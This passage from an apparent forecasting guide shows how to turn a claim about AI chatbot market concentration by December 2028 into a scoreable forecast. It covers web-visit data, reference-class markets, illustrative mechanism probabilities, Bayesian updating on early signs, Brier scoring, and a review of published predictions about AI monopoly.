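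Even figures from one company can differ. Comscore put ChatGPT at about 34 million US desktop visitors in March 2026, but its *Q1 2026 AI Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 87 million desktop visitors for the same month. The report also gives Microsoft's Copilot 44 million visitors, compared with 5 million in the other count, presumably because it includes more of the places where each assistant appears.

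Headlines about market share can omit the measure used. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) appeared in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026) attributes the figure, 46.4%, to the research firm Sensor Tower, which counts unique users. In the app data that Fortune published, ChatGPT's share had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% by January, while its share of worldwide web visits stayed above half.

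For the worked forecast, web visits are a reasonable choice because Similarweb estimates them every month with one method. The full claim could read as follows:

- In December 2028, one company's chatbots will receive more than 60.0% of US web visits to general-purpose AI chatbots.
- The data are Similarweb's estimates, as Momentic publishes them in January 2029. If Momentic has stopped, Similarweb's own figures replace them.
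- The count includes every standalone chatbot with over 50 million web visits a month worldwide, at all of its addresses.
- A chatbot counts for the company that runs it, whoever made the model behind it.
- If neither source has published a figure by the end of March 2029, the forecast is void.

The rule about addresses comes from a real case. Microsoft moved Copilot to a new website in the autumn of 2026, and Momentic had to restate Copilot's September share from 0.6% to 0.8%. The rule about size allows new assistants to be counted. A list fixed in 2021 would have left out ChatGPT.

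Web visits also miss most use in apps and all use inside other products. If agents start working on their own computers, people may visit chatbots' websites less while depending on chatbots more. A second forecast on the Pew question would guard against mistaking fewer visits for less use.

### Choosing reference classes

Markets with some of the same forces as frontier AI give a starting point:

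| Market | Large firms | One firm above 60% in the US? | Force usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | One: Google | Yes, about 90% | Data feedback and defaults |
| Mobile operating systems | Two: Apple and Google | No, though Apple is close | Indirect network effects between users and app developers |
| Game consoles | Three: Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft | No | Indirect network effects, which multihoming and exclusive games weaken |
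| Cloud computing | Three: Amazon, Microsoft and Google | No | Economies of scale and switching costs |
| Ride-hailing | Two in the US: Uber and Lyft | Yes, Uber has roughly three quarters | Local network effects, since more drivers in a city mean shorter waits |

One firm has a market share above 60% in two of the five markets, which suggests a starting probability of 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be far from that. The five markets are also famous partly because a few firms came to dominate them. Web hosting and mobile games have hundreds of suppliers, and people rarely cite them in arguments about concentration. Including such markets would make the list fairer and lower the proportion with a dominant firm.

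The best reference class also depends on the layer of the market. Selling model access to businesses resembles cloud computing, where costs are high and customers sign contracts. Consumer chat looks more like search, and agents that deal with hotels and restaurants could come to resemble ride-hailing.

A forecaster can also ignore other markets and look at how much the share itself has moved. Momentic's growth rates imply that ChatGPT's US share of web visits was about 75% in October 2025 and 59% in July 2026, before it recovered to 62.9% in October. The answer to the 60% question therefore changed twice in a few months. If a typical yearly change is 12 points, as it was over the last year, and rises are as likely as falls, the typical change over the 26 months to December 2028 is:

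12 × √(26 ÷ 12) ≈ 18 points

If changes are normally distributed, a share that starts 2.9 points above the line has about a 57% chance of ending above it. One year is little evidence of the size of a typical change, and a larger typical change would bring the probability closer to 50%.

#### Why the voice assistant case counts for little

Voice assistants are one case, and people remember them because they disappointed. Suppose forecasts that a few firms will control a new technology come true either 20% or 80% of the time, and a forecaster wants to know which. A failed forecast picked at random would be good evidence for 20%, because failures are four times as common at that rate as at 80%. But someone who looks for a failed forecast will find one at either rate, so the failure is no evidence about the rate. Someone who looked for a success could have chosen mobile operating systems, where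 two firms supply nearly every phone, and concluded that such forecasts usually come true.

The case is more useful for how mechanisms work. It shows, for example, that a large number of skills need not bring users, and that a company can sell 100 million devices without changing how people shop. Those lessons carry over to frontier AI only as far as the two markets are alike, and they differ in several ways:

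- People pay for frontier AI, while Alexa earned almost nothing directly. The market can therefore support more suppliers, but it is also much more worth controlling.
- Frontier models improve much faster than Alexa did, which gives rivals more chances to overtake but could also let one firm pull away.
- Businesses are major customers, and moving software built around a model costs them far more than changing speakers cost a household.
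- People can use frontier AI on any device with a browser, so owning the phone matters less at the start.
- Independent companies lead. OpenAI and Anthropic need sales or investors to survive, while the owners of voice assistants could carry their losses for years.

The similarities matter as well. Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are all involved again, and Google is again using its position on phones.

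### Giving the mechanisms probabilities

The next step is to ask what could put one firm above 60%, and how likely each route is. All the percentages in this table are illustrative, and a forecaster should replace them with their own:

| Main development by December 2028 | Probability | Chance of one firm above 60% if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' models stay about as good and people spread their use | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
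| Stored memory and settings keep people where they are | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Defaults on phones and in browsers move people to Gemini | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Agents bring strong network effects and the market tips | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| One developer's research lead compounds | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **38%** |

The developments will overlap, so each row covers the case where its development matters most. Without this rule, the probabilities could add up to more than 100%.

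Chatbots have shown little sign of network effects so far, and agents that might have them are new, so tipping gets only 10%. Defaults get 25% because chat is now a habit that a default could redirect. But few bundles push out the leader, so the route through Gemini mostly ends with a divided market. Switching costs tend to preserve existing shares, and ChatGPT's share is just above the threshold, so the switching-costs row gets 60%.

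The table also shows where two forecasters disagree. If one gives a 40% probability that agents will tip the market and the other gives 10%, they can argue about agents instead of about whether AI "tends towards monopoly".

The three estimates are 40% from other markets, 57% from the share's own history and 38% from the mechanisms, which average 45%. A simple average is crude, but none of the three is good enough to be given most of the weight.

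### Naming the early signs

A sign is useful if it is much more likely under one development than under the others. Take multihoming. In June 2026, 43% of the people in Zou's survey named more than one main assistant across six kinds of task. If agents were tipping the market, that share should fall. Suppose the chance of seeing it below 30% by June 2028 is 70% if the market is tipping and 20% otherwise. If it does fall that far, the probability of tipping rises from 10% to:

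(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 28%

If the other four rows shrink in proportion, the table's total rises from 38% to about 48%. A sign that looks dramatic may justify only a modest change to the forecast, because the development it points to was unlikely to begin with.

Other signs for this forecast come with natural dates:

- In late 2027, a year after Google began replacing its Assistant on phones, check whether Gemini's share is still falling. It dropped from 28.6% of worldwide web visits in June 2026 to 24.7% in October. A rise would support the row on defaults, though phone apps would show it sooner than websites.
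- When the US appeals court rules on Google's search case, a ban on payments for defaults would weaken the same row.
- Each month, compare Claude and Gemini in the US. Claude was only 33 million visits behind in October 2026, after growing 19% in a month. Two strong rivals make it harder for anyone to stay above 60%.
- In December 2027, check ChatGPT's US share itself. Anything above 75% or below 50% should move the forecast a long way.

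A forecaster should write down each change to a forecast with its date and reason, and keep the old number. Otherwise they can easily remember the last forecast as the first one.

### Scoring the result

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.8² = 0.64, while one who gives it 0.3 scores 0.09. Someone who always says 0.5 always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

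Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but publishes p. The score they should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is smallest when the published probability equals the forecaster's true belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 has an expected score of 0.24 if they publish 0.4, and 0.33 if they publish 0.1 to look bold.

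Mizuho and RBC each forecast device sales and shopping revenue for 2020. Both device forecasts probably came true, and both shopping forecasts failed. Someone who had given all four an 80% chance would have an average score of (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.64) ÷ 4 = 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%. The two shopping forecasts failed for the same reason, so they are closer to one mistake than two.

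The illustrative 45% forecast will score about 0.30 if one firm is above 60% in December 2028 and 0.20 if none is. Neither score would be much evidence of the forecaster's skill, since events with a probability of 45% happen almost half the time. Scores on several questions with different dates and sources would be better evidence. These could include businesses' API spending in 2027 and the lag of open-weight models.

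### Scoring predictions about AI

Most published predictions about the structure of the AI market cannot be given a Brier score because they include no probability. Many also lack a date or a measure, but some can be partly scored.

Legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the machine learning industry has the features of a natural monopoly. As *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarizes the reasoning in this article and a later one by Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, training is so expensive that it deters rivals, and data feedback then makes a small lead impossible to overcome. On this view, governments should act early, for instance by regulating prices or funding a public alternative.

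This prediction is wrong so far if it means that one firm will supply frontier AI, but right if it means that a few will, since Goldstein and Salib themselves count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. In the strict sense, natural monopoly concerns only the cost of supply, so counting firms can neither confirm nor refute it.

Goldstein and Salib dispute the prediction mainly on two grounds. They argue that six months after the best model is trained, training an equally good one costs a fraction as much, so followers will keep competing, probably indefinitely. They also argue that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and learns from verified answers. Engineers who build good environments therefore matter more than a large number of users.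 This weakens Narechania's argument about the data loop more than the one about cost, because the environments and the computing power to run them are fixed costs too.

Others can check the six-month figure. It is about right on public tests but too optimistic on private ones, where the lag was eight to ten months.

In March 2026, Grogan predicted that open-weight models would make frontier AI a commodity rather than a monopoly, and that companies that build applications would displace the model developers. Grogan set no date, and the predicted fall in valuations has not happened. Ermut (2026), in *LLM Market Share*, found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had 51% of developer usage in November 2025 but only about 7% of web visits. By that count, commoditisation had gone much further among software developers than among the public.

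Other predictions are vaguer. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, wrote that companies expect the best general models to capture "the vast majority of the market", without giving a number or a date. Several of them work at Martian, which develops the alternative they recommend, routing between models. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) calls concentration the "default trajectory" of the market. The word "default" makes the claim hard to refute, because if the market doesn't concentrate, one can always say that something intervened. Voice forecasts have not become more precise either. *Building Voice-Enabled Apps is Easier Than You May Think*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company that Andrew Ng founded, says most people don't appreciate how pervasive voice interfaces will become, but gives no measure or date.

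| Prediction | Measure | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania, 2022: machine learning is a natural monopoly | None | None | Wrong if it means one firm, right if it means a few |
| Quirke and colleagues, 2025: companies expect winner-take-all | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| Grogan, 2026: open-weight models make frontier AI a commodity | Valuations, in part | None | Wrong on valuations so far; partly right for developers |
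| Goldstein and Salib, 2026: followers stay about six months behind | Lag in months | None | Right on public tests, too optimistic on private ones |
| *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, 2026: concentration by default | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| *Dream machine*, 2026: the market resembles cloud computing in 2024 | None | 2031 | Not yet due |

*Dream machine* (2026) comes closest to a proper forecast. It predicts that by 2031 the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have weakened and the AI model market will look more like the cloud market of 2024, though its author holds the timeline loosely. It doesn't define how to measure "look like". In 2025 the three largest cloud companies had 63% of revenue, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026. The forecast could be scored if it predicted, for example,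 that the three largest suppliers of model access will have less than 70% of API spending in 2031. Without such a threshold, if three firms held 63% of the market, *Dream machine* could claim that the monopoly had cracked and *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* could claim that the market had concentrated.
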